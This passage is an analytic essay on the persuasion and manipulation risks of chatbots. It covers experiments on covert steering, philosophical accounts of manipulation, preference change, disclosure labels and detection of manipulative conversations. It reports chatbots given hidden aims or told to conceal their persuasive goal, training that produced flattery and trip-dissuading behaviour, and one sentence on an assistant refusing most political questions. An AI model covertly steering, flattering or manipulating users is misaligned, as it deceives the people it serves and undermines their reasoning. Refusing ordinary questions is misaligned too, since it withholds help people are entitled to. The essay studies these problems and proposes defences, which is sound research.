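Experiments avoid the difficulty of getting people's attention. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), required participants to stay on the page with a persuasive chatbot for at least 30 seconds. Simon cites their estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. On those figures, AI is cheaper, but not by enough to transform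 a campaign.

The evidence about attention is more convincing than the evidence from election results. Nobody could spot a one-point shift in the results when polls miss by four points, and Republicans might have done even worse without their advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement is also a one-way message, not a conversation. The reply rate is an imperfect test of persuasion too, because campaigns used AI texting largely to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

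The shortage of attention also doesn't protect people from an assistant they already use. A campaign has to get a stranger to answer a text message, but users are already paying attention to a chatbot when they ask it something. The chatbot may still lack an occasion to raise a particular subject. Tadepalli deliberately doesn't cover some other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

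### Why covert steering might work better in shops

Covert persuasion redirected about 14 readers in 100 in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but it barely moved attitudes in Kalla's experiment. Three explanations for the difference are plausible, but no experiment has tested them.

People may hold firmer views about economic policy than about which free book to take, which probably accounts for part of the difference between politics and shopping. It cannot explain the difference within Kalla's experiment, because random assignment should have made views about equally firm in every group, and the open conversation still moved them by 0.36 SD. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so political views can evidently move quite far in conversation.

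Exposure is a more likely explanation for that gap. Every reader in the bookshop had come for a book, so the chatbot could promote the sponsored title to all of them, while Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the policy. If exposure is the main explanation, covert steering should have a stronger effect on the topics people ask about most.

The remaining possibility is that influence works best just before a decision. A reader picked her book within minutes of hearing about it, so a glowing description only had to affect her for that long. But a change in attitude towards a policy has to last until somebody asks about it, which may be weeks later.

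A result in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) fits this. People chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. But here too, a chatbot promoted a fund to every participant, and participants may have had no firm view about either fund, so the result is consistent with all three explanations.

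If closeness to the decision matters most, influence can add up across purchases without accumulating in any one user's mind. Suppose a million people each buy one item a month with a chatbot's help, and covert promotion redirects 5 purchases in 100, the low end of the estimate for the bookshop. The seller would gain 50,000 sales a month, or 600,000 a year, even if every shopper forgot the chatbot's advice overnight.

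### Whether chatbots push the same way

Small effects on opinion can change a society's average only if most of them point the same way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It used 7,500 scripted conversations to compare assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on topics that included abortion, Catalan independence and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The scripted users differed only in the political identity they revealed before asking their question.

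The assistants differed widely on the contested political topics, and their answers depended on who was asking. Claude, for example, refused to engage with most users on these topics. It engaged more often with conservatives but did not accommodate their views. People who ask the same question may therefore get agreement, an argument or a refusal, depending on which assistant they use.

Models look more alike when they edit what people write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from five families short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve posts or turn arguments into posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Automated classifiers scored each text's stance before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

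Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to their topic, except for posts about atheism, which it made less favourable. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions, perhaps because their training data included much of the same internet text. For the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the question, so the edits typically changed how strongly a post took its side, which a writer skimming the new version could easily miss.

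Companies can also set the direction of this influence. The social network X has a feature in which the chatbot Grok explains posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it for 78 posts about abortion. Of the claims Grok added to pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post, compared with a majority for pro-life posts. The difference came mainly from one line in X's published instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, neither of the two measures of bias was statistically significant. Gemma's edits leaned the opposite way on abortion, so the two tools would have pushed someone who used both in opposite directions.

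The direction of the push matters more than it may seem. The table assumes that a million people use chatbots, half of them support a policy, and a push changes support by 1 percentage point among those who receive it. The last row instead assumes that 600,000 people support the policy at the start and that the chatbot argues against each user's view, as Kalla's did.

| Direction of the pushes | Change in the number of supporters |
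|---|---|
| Everyone towards the policy | 10,000 more |
| 60% towards it, 40% away from it | 2,000 more |
| Half towards it, half away from it | None |
| Against each user's own view | 2,000 fewer |

If 10,000 of a million users move from opposing the policy to supporting it, the gap between the two sides changes by 20,000, which would decide a close referendum. The same 1% shift among a billion users would add 10 million supporters.

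If the pushes split evenly between the two sides, the average does not move, although many individuals may have changed their minds. A chatbot that opposes every user's view still shifts the average toward the smaller side, because more people leave the larger side than join it. These figures are also based on a change of exactly 1 point, but Kalla's estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

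### From one person to the next

The arithmetic above doesn't account for users talking to each other. A person whose view has shifted may influence friends, who may then influence others. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this spread with a mathematical model and simulations, but did not measure real people's opinions.

In their model, each person *i* starts with an opinion *x<sub>i</sub>*(0) between 0 and 1 and updates it at every step:

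*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = λ<sub>*i*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>*(0) + (1 − λ<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>* *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))

λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's stubbornness, the weight she keeps on her original opinion. *W<sub>ij</sub>* is person *j*'s influence on her, and *f* is what the AI does to an opinion when it edits a post. Having an AI pull every post slightly towards one view is like giving everyone the same extra friend, who never changes his mind.

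For a simple case, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove how much the network multiplies the AI's bias. They assume that everyone is equally stubborn, that influence is balanced across the network, and that each edit keeps a fraction *m* of the distance between the writer's opinion and the view that the AI favours. The average opinion eventually shifts by *K* times the change that one round of editing would make to people's original opinions, where

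*K* = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

If *m* is 0.9 and people keep a tenth of the weight on their original opinions (λ = 0.1), *K* is about 4.7. If they keep half the weight on their original opinions (λ = 0.5), *K* is about 0.9, so the network slightly dampens the bias. How much small influences spread therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which is hard to measure.

The simulations used real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users and real edits by Gemma, but the users' opinions and stubbornness were invented. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit everything they posted about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing.

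Multiplying Kalla's 0.034 SD by 8.9 would be a mistake, because the simulated AI changes what people publish at every step, while Kalla's chatbot tried to change what its users thought and had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. In the simulation, users also accept every edit, and readers take each edited post as the writer's real opinion. Real users can reject a suggested edit, and real readers may discount a post's enthusiasm if they suspect that an AI has polished it.

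## When does steering someone's preferences become manipulation?

A chatbot can change someone's mind completely without manipulating her. If it tells a shopper that the manufacturer has recalled the sofa she wants because the frame collapses, she will probably decide against buying it and be grateful. A sly remark may be manipulative even if it barely shifts her opinion. Whether influence is acceptable therefore depends on how it works rather than how large its effect is, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

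As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, people usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. But a great deal of influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, and not all of it seems wrong. Four invented cases help to show where the main accounts disagree:

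- **Honest opinion.** The woman asks a chatbot which sofa it prefers, and it answers truthfully, "I prefer the grey."
- **Constant praise.** A chatbot praises whichever sofa she picks.
- **Sponsored warmth.** A chatbot describes sponsored sofas warmly and all the others flatly. Every sentence is true.
- **Exercise coach.** A woman who wants to enjoy running asks a chatbot to praise her whenever she exercises.

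### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which interferes with a person's decision without her realising it. Persuasion and coercion are open, so the person knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she acted.

Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference between open influence and manipulation with someone who loves martinis but should not drink. In one version, his friends put the finest martinis in front of him. This is not manipulation, because he can see what they are doing and take it into account. In the other version, his friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He decides not to drink, and agrees that this is the better decision. Susser and colleagues still say that his friends manipulated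 him, because he did not know they had planned it.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work through psychological mechanisms that few smokers could describe, yet it would be strange to call them manipulative for that reason. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions, such as a smoker's rough understanding that the health authorities want to put her off smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, her assumption would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden in the sense relevant to manipulation.

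By this standard, sponsored warmth is manipulation if the shopper assumes that the chatbot describes every sofa even-handedly. Constant praise probably is too, since people normally assume that someone who compliments their choice would not have complimented just any choice. It remains unclear whether the honest opinion and the exercise coach are manipulative.

A "Sponsored" label makes it less clear whether a chatbot's steering is manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. If a chatbot promotes a sponsored sofa by making the others sound dull, the label reveals the objective but not the method. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most of the persuasive effect remained when readers saw labels. Treating disclosure as sufficient would therefore mean excusing a chatbot that still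 redirects many shoppers.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation isn't hidden. He borrows an example in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She may see that he wants her to feel guilty and still cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues would answer that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in either couldn't resist it, which makes it coercion, or acted on bad reasons.

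That answer keeps the definition simple, but it doesn't fit every case. Some diners in the experiment by Dubiel and colleagues followed a voice agent's advice because they felt guilty and did not want to upset it. Nobody coerced them, and saying only that they had bad reasons leaves out the pressure they felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other accounts that treat such pressure as manipulation, for example when a patient takes a drug mainly because her doctor would be upset if she refused.

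Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, a target who spots the trick has not been manipulated, so whether manipulation occurred would depend on how alert the target was. In the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, for example, the assistant could have manipulated only the people who did not notice its steering. Susser and colleagues have a partial reply. They accept that manipulation has to succeed, but they judge companies by their "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This seems good enough for judging a product, because a company writes the assistant's instructions before it knows which customers will notice.

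### Influence that gets round a person's reasoning

On other accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers very few cases. It would cover a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without any thought, but such advertisements almost certainly do not work that well. A shopper who hears an unenthusiastic description of the green sofa still thinks about which sofa to buy, so the description does not bypass their reason.

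Under a looser definition, any influence that works by something other than reasons is manipulation. This is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, a smart suit at a job interview and perhaps a friendly tone of voice.

On more promising versions, the test is whether the influence makes a person's reasoning worse. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and uses that person's own reasoning to do it. This describes sponsored warmth well. The shopper may compare the descriptions carefully, but the chatbot has written them so that a careful comparison favours the sponsored sofa. Constant praise would also qualify if it was meant to stop her from reconsidering.

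Whether the exercise coach's praise counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning or making it worse. Praise that strengthened the runner's habit without any thought on her part would literally bypass her reasoning. But she already believes that she has good reasons to exercise, and the praise helps her act on them, so it is hard to say that it has made her reasoning worse.

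### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray by moving one of three psychological levers (belief, desire and emotion) away from its ideal setting. In his account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person believes she has reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

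This account covers true statements that mislead. Noggle gives the example of a charity collector who never mentions that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. Sponsored warmth is similar because the chatbot says nothing false but draws the shopper's attention away from the merits of the other sofas.

Noggle defines "ideal" by what the influencer believes would be ideal for the target, rather than by the target's own standards. He models this on lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. This means that people can always tell whether they are manipulating someone, which would be useful in a moral rule.

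Two salesmen can therefore say exactly the same words when only one of them is manipulating the customer. A salesman who gushes about the grey sofa because he thinks it is right for her may be mistaken or pushy, but he isn't manipulating her. He is manipulating her if he thinks the green one would suit her better and gushes about the grey one for the commission. Whether constant praise is manipulative likewise depends on whether the person giving it believes it.

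Noggle's view of the exercise coach is clear from a similar case he discusses. He considers it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do.

The account is harder to apply to chatbots because it requires the influencer to have a view about what is ideal for the user. A language model may have no such view, or none that anyone can establish, and the company behind it may never have considered the topic being discussed, such as sofas.

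### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example of a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win her the election. The voters may hear good reasons, but Klenk thinks the politician is still acting manipulatively because she would have used anything that worked.

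Constantly praising users and describing a sponsored sofa more warmly than others are both manipulation if the company chose these behaviors because they please customers or sell sofas. Labeling the sofa as sponsored doesn't change this, because the chatbot still describes it more warmly for the same reason.

The exercise coach also counts as manipulative on Klenk's account. It praises the runner because praise gets her out of the house, not because praise shows her why running is worthwhile. Klenk accepts the same result for parents and nudge designers, who may care whether someone has good reasons to act but choose a method for its effectiveness. However, he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents who manipulate small children often do nothing wrong. Klenk and Noggle could therefore agree that the coach is harmless and disagree only about whether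 to call it manipulative.

The table compares the accounts, leaving aside for now whether a chatbot can have the necessary intentions.

| Case | Hidden influence | Worse reasoning | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest opinion | No | No | No | Only if it aims to sway her and does not care about giving reasons |
| Constant praise | Yes, if she takes it as a real judgement | Yes, if it is meant to stop her thinking again | Only if the influencer doesn't believe it | Yes |
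| Sponsored warmth | Yes, unless she knows about it | Yes | Yes, unless the influencer thinks the sponsored sofas are best for her | Yes |
| Exercise coach | No | Probably not | No | Yes, but it may be permissible |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about cases where a sponsor pays for a chatbot's warmth without the shopper knowing. If a company scripted "I prefer the grey" for a chatbot that has no preference, the answer is deceptive, and most of these accounts would condemn it.

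Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to software, but it may be too broad. A chatbot's friendly tone is rarely meant to reveal reasons, so much ordinary politeness could count as manipulation when it helps the chatbot influence the user. Klenk himself says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI systems remains a key challenge.

### If all conversation influences people

Some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a chatbot that describes two sofas has to mention one first. Defenders of nudges argue that if people will be influenced anyway, choosing the arrangement deliberately is not manipulative, and the arrangement may as well help them.

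Steering can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. That doesn't excuse him when he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a chatbot recommending sofas has to name one first, but the company doesn't have to choose the one that earns it the most money.

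Defenders of nudges accept that there are limits. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which bans a government from choosing a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. Their practical reason is that a government that breaks this principle risks serious embarrassment if people find out.

If we extend the test from governments to companies, the honest opinion and the exercise coach pass easily. Constant praise would probably fail, because the compliments would become worthless if the company announced that its chatbot compliments every choice. Whether sponsored warmth passes depends on how much the company has to defend. Many shops would willingly admit to promoting their partners' products, but few would want to explain that their chatbot describes everything else in a way that makes customers lose interest.

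The test has two weaknesses. It depends on what a company would be willing to say in public, not on what the shopper knows during the conversation. A company that is hard to embarrass can also pass it more easily.

It would be a mistake to condemn all deliberate influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss proposals to classify all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative. They point out that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to influence, as when they ask a recommender system to get them to learn more maths or use the exercise coach.

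The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often benign, with courtship as her main example. She doubts that an autonomous person would want to be entirely free of them. But people who are dating expect and accept some charm and concealment, while a shopper who asks for advice about fabric has not agreed to anything similar.

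### Whether manipulation requires intent

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. The furnishing assistant, for example, scores higher once its user likes plain rooms. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It is not strictly necessary either, since an untrained system producing random output could say something manipulative by chance.

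Under this definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition doesn't require the system to have a humanlike mind or relieve its designers of responsibility.

The main argument for requiring intent is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. For example, a system trying out different behaviours during training might once say something covert and harmful that happens to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that included this would be too broad. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly uses intent to separate chance events from a systematic pattern.

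The argument against requiring intent is that there is no agreed way to measure it. One proposal is to test whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a customer is choosing between a grey sofa and a green one, and a chatbot keeps complimenting the grey one. Researchers then tell the chatbot that the customer distrusts compliments. If it starts raising doubts about the green sofa instead, the compliments look like a means of selling the grey one, but if it keeps complimenting the grey sofa, they look more like a habit.

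Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, as does Noggle. Their accounts have trouble with the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to talk users out of trips without anyone asking it to. Under either account, this is manipulation only if the model itself had the right kind of intention. Klenk's 2024 account can count it as manipulation without such an intention, because it replaces intention with function. He argues that a recommender system may have the function of keeping people engaged even if no individual intended its effect on them.

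Human manipulators don't always have a clear plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others by trying to get their own way and being reckless about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a related approach to algorithms, in which a system counts as manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This approach fits chatbots that companies train on users' ratings. The companies want approval, and they have known since OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o that training for it can produce flattery.

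Intent seems to matter more to how much someone is to blame than to whether the user has a complaint. If an agent talks a shopper out of a green sofa by slanting its descriptions, she has much the same reason to object whether a manager ordered the slant or training produced it.

Harm is no easier to use as a test. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where making people donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations. The change may do a lot of good, but it works partly because people do not bother to reconsider the default. They also discuss defining an action as harmful to someone if she would have been better off without it. If the action has changed what she likes, this definition leaves it unclear whether her old or new tastes should count.

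### Why later approval is not enough

Preferences need separate treatment because people often have nothing to check them against. If a chatbot persuades someone that velvet fades, they can find out whether it does, but they can't look up whether they ought to like green.

Noggle's ideal is that a desire should fit what a person believes she has reason to do. This makes sense for running, but it helps little when someone wants a green sofa only because she likes green. If a chatbot makes her fond of grey instead, it has not obviously moved her away from any ideal. To criticise the change, we have to look at how it happened or what she thinks of it.

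In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that behaviour often leads to new preferences, so a technique that influences behaviour can end up changing what people want. They therefore reject the defence that most steering changes only what people do and leaves their tastes alone. If they are right, an assurance that a nudge respects people's existing goals may not stay true for long.

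Carroll and colleagues suggest asking the people concerned. For example, a company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, then ask them after a change whether they approve of it. The two answers may agree or conflict.

| Before the change | After the change | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| She wants it | She approves | The change was probably legitimate |
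| She wants it | She regrets it | She agreed to it, but it did not turn out well for her |
| She objects | She approves | Unclear |
| She objects | She regrets it | The change was probably not legitimate |

The third combination is the difficult one. Suppose the woman in the furnishing example would have hated the idea of coming to prefer plain rooms, but after the chatbot's praise changes her taste, she thinks her plain living room is lovely. She is judging the room by the taste the chatbot gave her, so she would approve of it whether the chatbot had educated her or tricked her. Almost any method that changed her taste would therefore pass a test based on her later approval. Similarly, the readers who kept their books after Salvi and colleagues told them about the steering showed that they wanted the books, but their choice doesn't show that the steering was fair.

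Her earlier objection doesn't settle whether she was wronged, either. Many people have dreaded going to an opera and then loved it, and it would be odd to say that whoever took them had wronged them.

It would help to tell the woman exactly how her taste changed and then ask her again. She would still judge by her new taste, but she might object to the method even though she likes the result. An objection would be stronger evidence than approval, because the influence made approval more likely.

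### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues, who use "preference" for any liking or disliking, distinguish two kinds. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes she did not. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, someone might be happy to acquire a taste for something by learning about it, but not by becoming addicted to it.

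Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible changes in preference from manipulation partly by how a person acquired her new preferences. It isn't enough that she wants to have them. The paper cites Colburn's argument that unconscious methods violate autonomy because people influenced this way can't correctly understand why they want what they want.

The distinction explains why the exercise coach seems acceptable. The runner wants to enjoy running, and she chose praise to help her do so. The sofa buyer may not mind liking grey, but she may object strongly to having acquired the taste from a chatbot whose enthusiasm a manufacturer paid for.

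People don't always have clear or consistent views about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that people often resolve conflicts between preferences differently depending on the circumstances and on how someone presents the issue. A weak wish to be different should not automatically override a strong current preference. Most people have probably never thought about how their taste in furniture ought to develop, so if a company asked them, they might make up an answer on the spot.

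A chatbot can influence these higher preferences as well. If it persuades the woman that she is a calm, understated person, she may start to want understated tastes. She would then approve of becoming fond of grey, but by a standard the chatbot had helped to create. Using a record of what she wanted before the conversations would avoid this problem, but it would also hold her to wishes she may have had good reason to give up.

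Even a clear answer may not settle what a company should do. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies' interests can conflict with what users want for themselves, as when someone wants to spend less time on a platform that earns money from her attention. Some wishes may also be wrong to honour, such as wanting to become more hostile towards a group of people.

### Using public deliberation as a standard

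Researchers can compare a chatbot's influence with that of a process many people already consider fair, instead of asking users whether they approve. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll for this comparison. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The participants then receive balanced information, discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts. Finally, the organisers ask for their views again.

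Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed some of the proposals with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

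Across the proposals, average opinions tended to shift in a similar way after the chatbot conversations and after the polls. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so the discussions seem to have been responsible. The six models did not differ significantly in their overall effect on opinions, though people found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

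Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. On scales from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls, but it grew by a negligible 0.03 after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the conversations, but this widening did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the contrast, but they did not test this.

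They treat agreement with the polls as initial evidence, not proof, that a chatbot's influence is desirable. They are right to be cautious, because a fair method and an unfair one can lead to the same opinion. Susser and colleagues say the martini drinker's friends manipulated him by secretly posting articles about calories, even though he might well have reached the same decision by careful thought. A chatbot that flattered people into the opinions they would have formed at a deliberative poll would score well on this benchmark.

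The polls are also a disputable standard. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that whoever selects the information people receive cannot be completely neutral. The value they place on deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all their data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date as the facts change. A chatbot might even do better than a poll, for example by giving people important information that the organisers left out, but it would then score worse on the benchmark.

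Taste raises a more basic difficulty. Citizens have to live under the same tax system, so each has reason to listen to what the others think of it, but the woman does not have to share her sofa with a random sample of the public. She might learn from a group discussion how well velvet wears, but if most of the group came to prefer grey, that would give her no reason to prefer it too.

A closer equivalent would be the taste she would develop by trying many sofas without recommendations. But she can't develop her taste both with and without the chatbot, so researchers could only compare shoppers who used it with shoppers who didn't. The two groups' average tastes might match even if the chatbot had led many individuals to tastes they would never have developed on their own.

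## What protects users, and how should an assistant respond to their tastes?

Unfair influence on someone's taste is hard to identify or undo afterwards, so it would be better to prevent it or help people resist it. The easiest way to try is to put a notice on the screen, and two sets of experiments from 2026 tested what such a notice should contain.

### Labels and warnings

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two notices in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each person rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

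A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and on a banner during it. For the rest, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

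The label made no practical difference. Almost everyone who saw it remembered it, but it added no new information, since 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label thought they had seen one.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. People who read them argued back more in their minds and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, so the disclosure seems to have made them think more critically without provoking much reactance. They also disapproved more of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it, which gives companies a reason not to disclose such instructions voluntarily.

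Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. The order to conceal the goal may have put people off by itself, and a company that gives no such order would have nothing as damaging to disclose. The notice also depends on the company to write it truthfully, and people might stop reading it once they have seen it many times.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. This warning can be given without knowing a chatbot's instructions. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly assigned side if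 that view was near the middle of the scale.

Across both experiments, the warning reduced opinion change by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. The true figure is less certain than that range suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two methods weight topics differently. However, some of the 8.42 points may have been the usual drift of strong opinions towards the middle, which a warning could not prevent, so the reduction in actual persuasion may have been larger than a quarter.

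Some people in the Grok experiment saw a general warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take. They moved 3.50 points less than people who saw no warning. Those who saw only the general warning moved 3.23 points less, so the extra detail made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because a general warning can also cover steering that nobody ordered, such as a preference for grey sofas that comes from a chatbot's training and doesn't appear in its instructions.

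The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI (a drop of 0.83 points out of 100). But the experiments did not test whether it made people ignore good advice. A warning that halved the effect of every recommendation would protect a shopper from a paid promotion, but would also make her less likely to listen when the chatbot told her a sofa's frame was weak.

### Why the bookshop labels did less

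These results seem to conflict with the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because within the margin of error the labels could have removed up to 44 per cent of the chatbot's effect, close to the reduction from the political warnings.

If the difference is real, part of it may come from what the researchers measured. A label can halve a shift in opinion on a 100-point scale, but a reader either picks a book or doesn't. Suppose five books suit a reader about equally, and the chatbot's enthusiasm makes one seem 20 points better than the rest. If a label leads her to discount half of that enthusiasm, the book still seems 10 points better, so she still chooses it.

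People also need grounds for disagreeing with what a chatbot tells them. A voter who learns that a chatbot is pushing a policy can usually think of an objection to the policy. A reader who has never heard of any of the five books knows to discount the praise, but she still can't tell which book she would have preferred without it. The same difficulty may explain why disclosing a bank's interest made no difference in Herweg's experiment on index funds.

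A better notice for shops might therefore disclose how the assistant promotes sponsored products, as well as the sponsorship itself. It could read, "This assistant describes sponsored sofas more warmly than the others." It could also link to descriptions that the sponsor had no part in, so that shoppers could compare them. No experiment has tested either change yet.

### Whether software can spot harmful steering

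Notices leave users to protect themselves. A company or regulator could instead use software to read conversations and flag those in which a chatbot steers someone against their interests.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods do this. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim that served someone else, such as getting people to spend money or give up personal data. In others, it had a hidden aim to help the user, or no hidden aim. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

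The researchers then used prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion to score every conversation. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a very weak correlation (0.14).

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change in belief directly. Four models' predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the standard deviation of the real changes was about 22, so guessing the average change every time would have been nearly as accurate. Telling the models about the person's background and personality did not consistently help.

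The results show that a company should not treat a low manipulation score as evidence that a conversation had little effect, but they do not show that the detectors are useless. The detectors look for manipulative language, and a manipulative reply can fail to influence a user while a mild one succeeds. People's ratings also vary by chance, which limits how well any score can match them.

Subtle steering may be the hardest kind to predict. GPT-4o's predictions were best (a correlation of 0.54) when the chatbot used personal information with a harmful aim, perhaps because the chatbot's strategy was easy to see. All four models did worst when the chatbot used personal information with a helpful aim.

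Faint praise is even harder to detect, because a sentence like "Green could work" is unobjectionable on its own. An auditor would have to compare many conversations. She could send the same scripted customer to a shop's assistant hundreds of times to ask about the same two sofas, and swap which one earns the shop more. If the assistant spoke more warmly about whichever sofa earned more, she would have found steering that she couldn't have detected from any single transcript. To test for a colour preference learned in training, she could swap the colours in the product descriptions and leave everything else unchanged.

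### What an instruction to be accurate can and can't do

Developers can also try to change what the chatbot says. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it.

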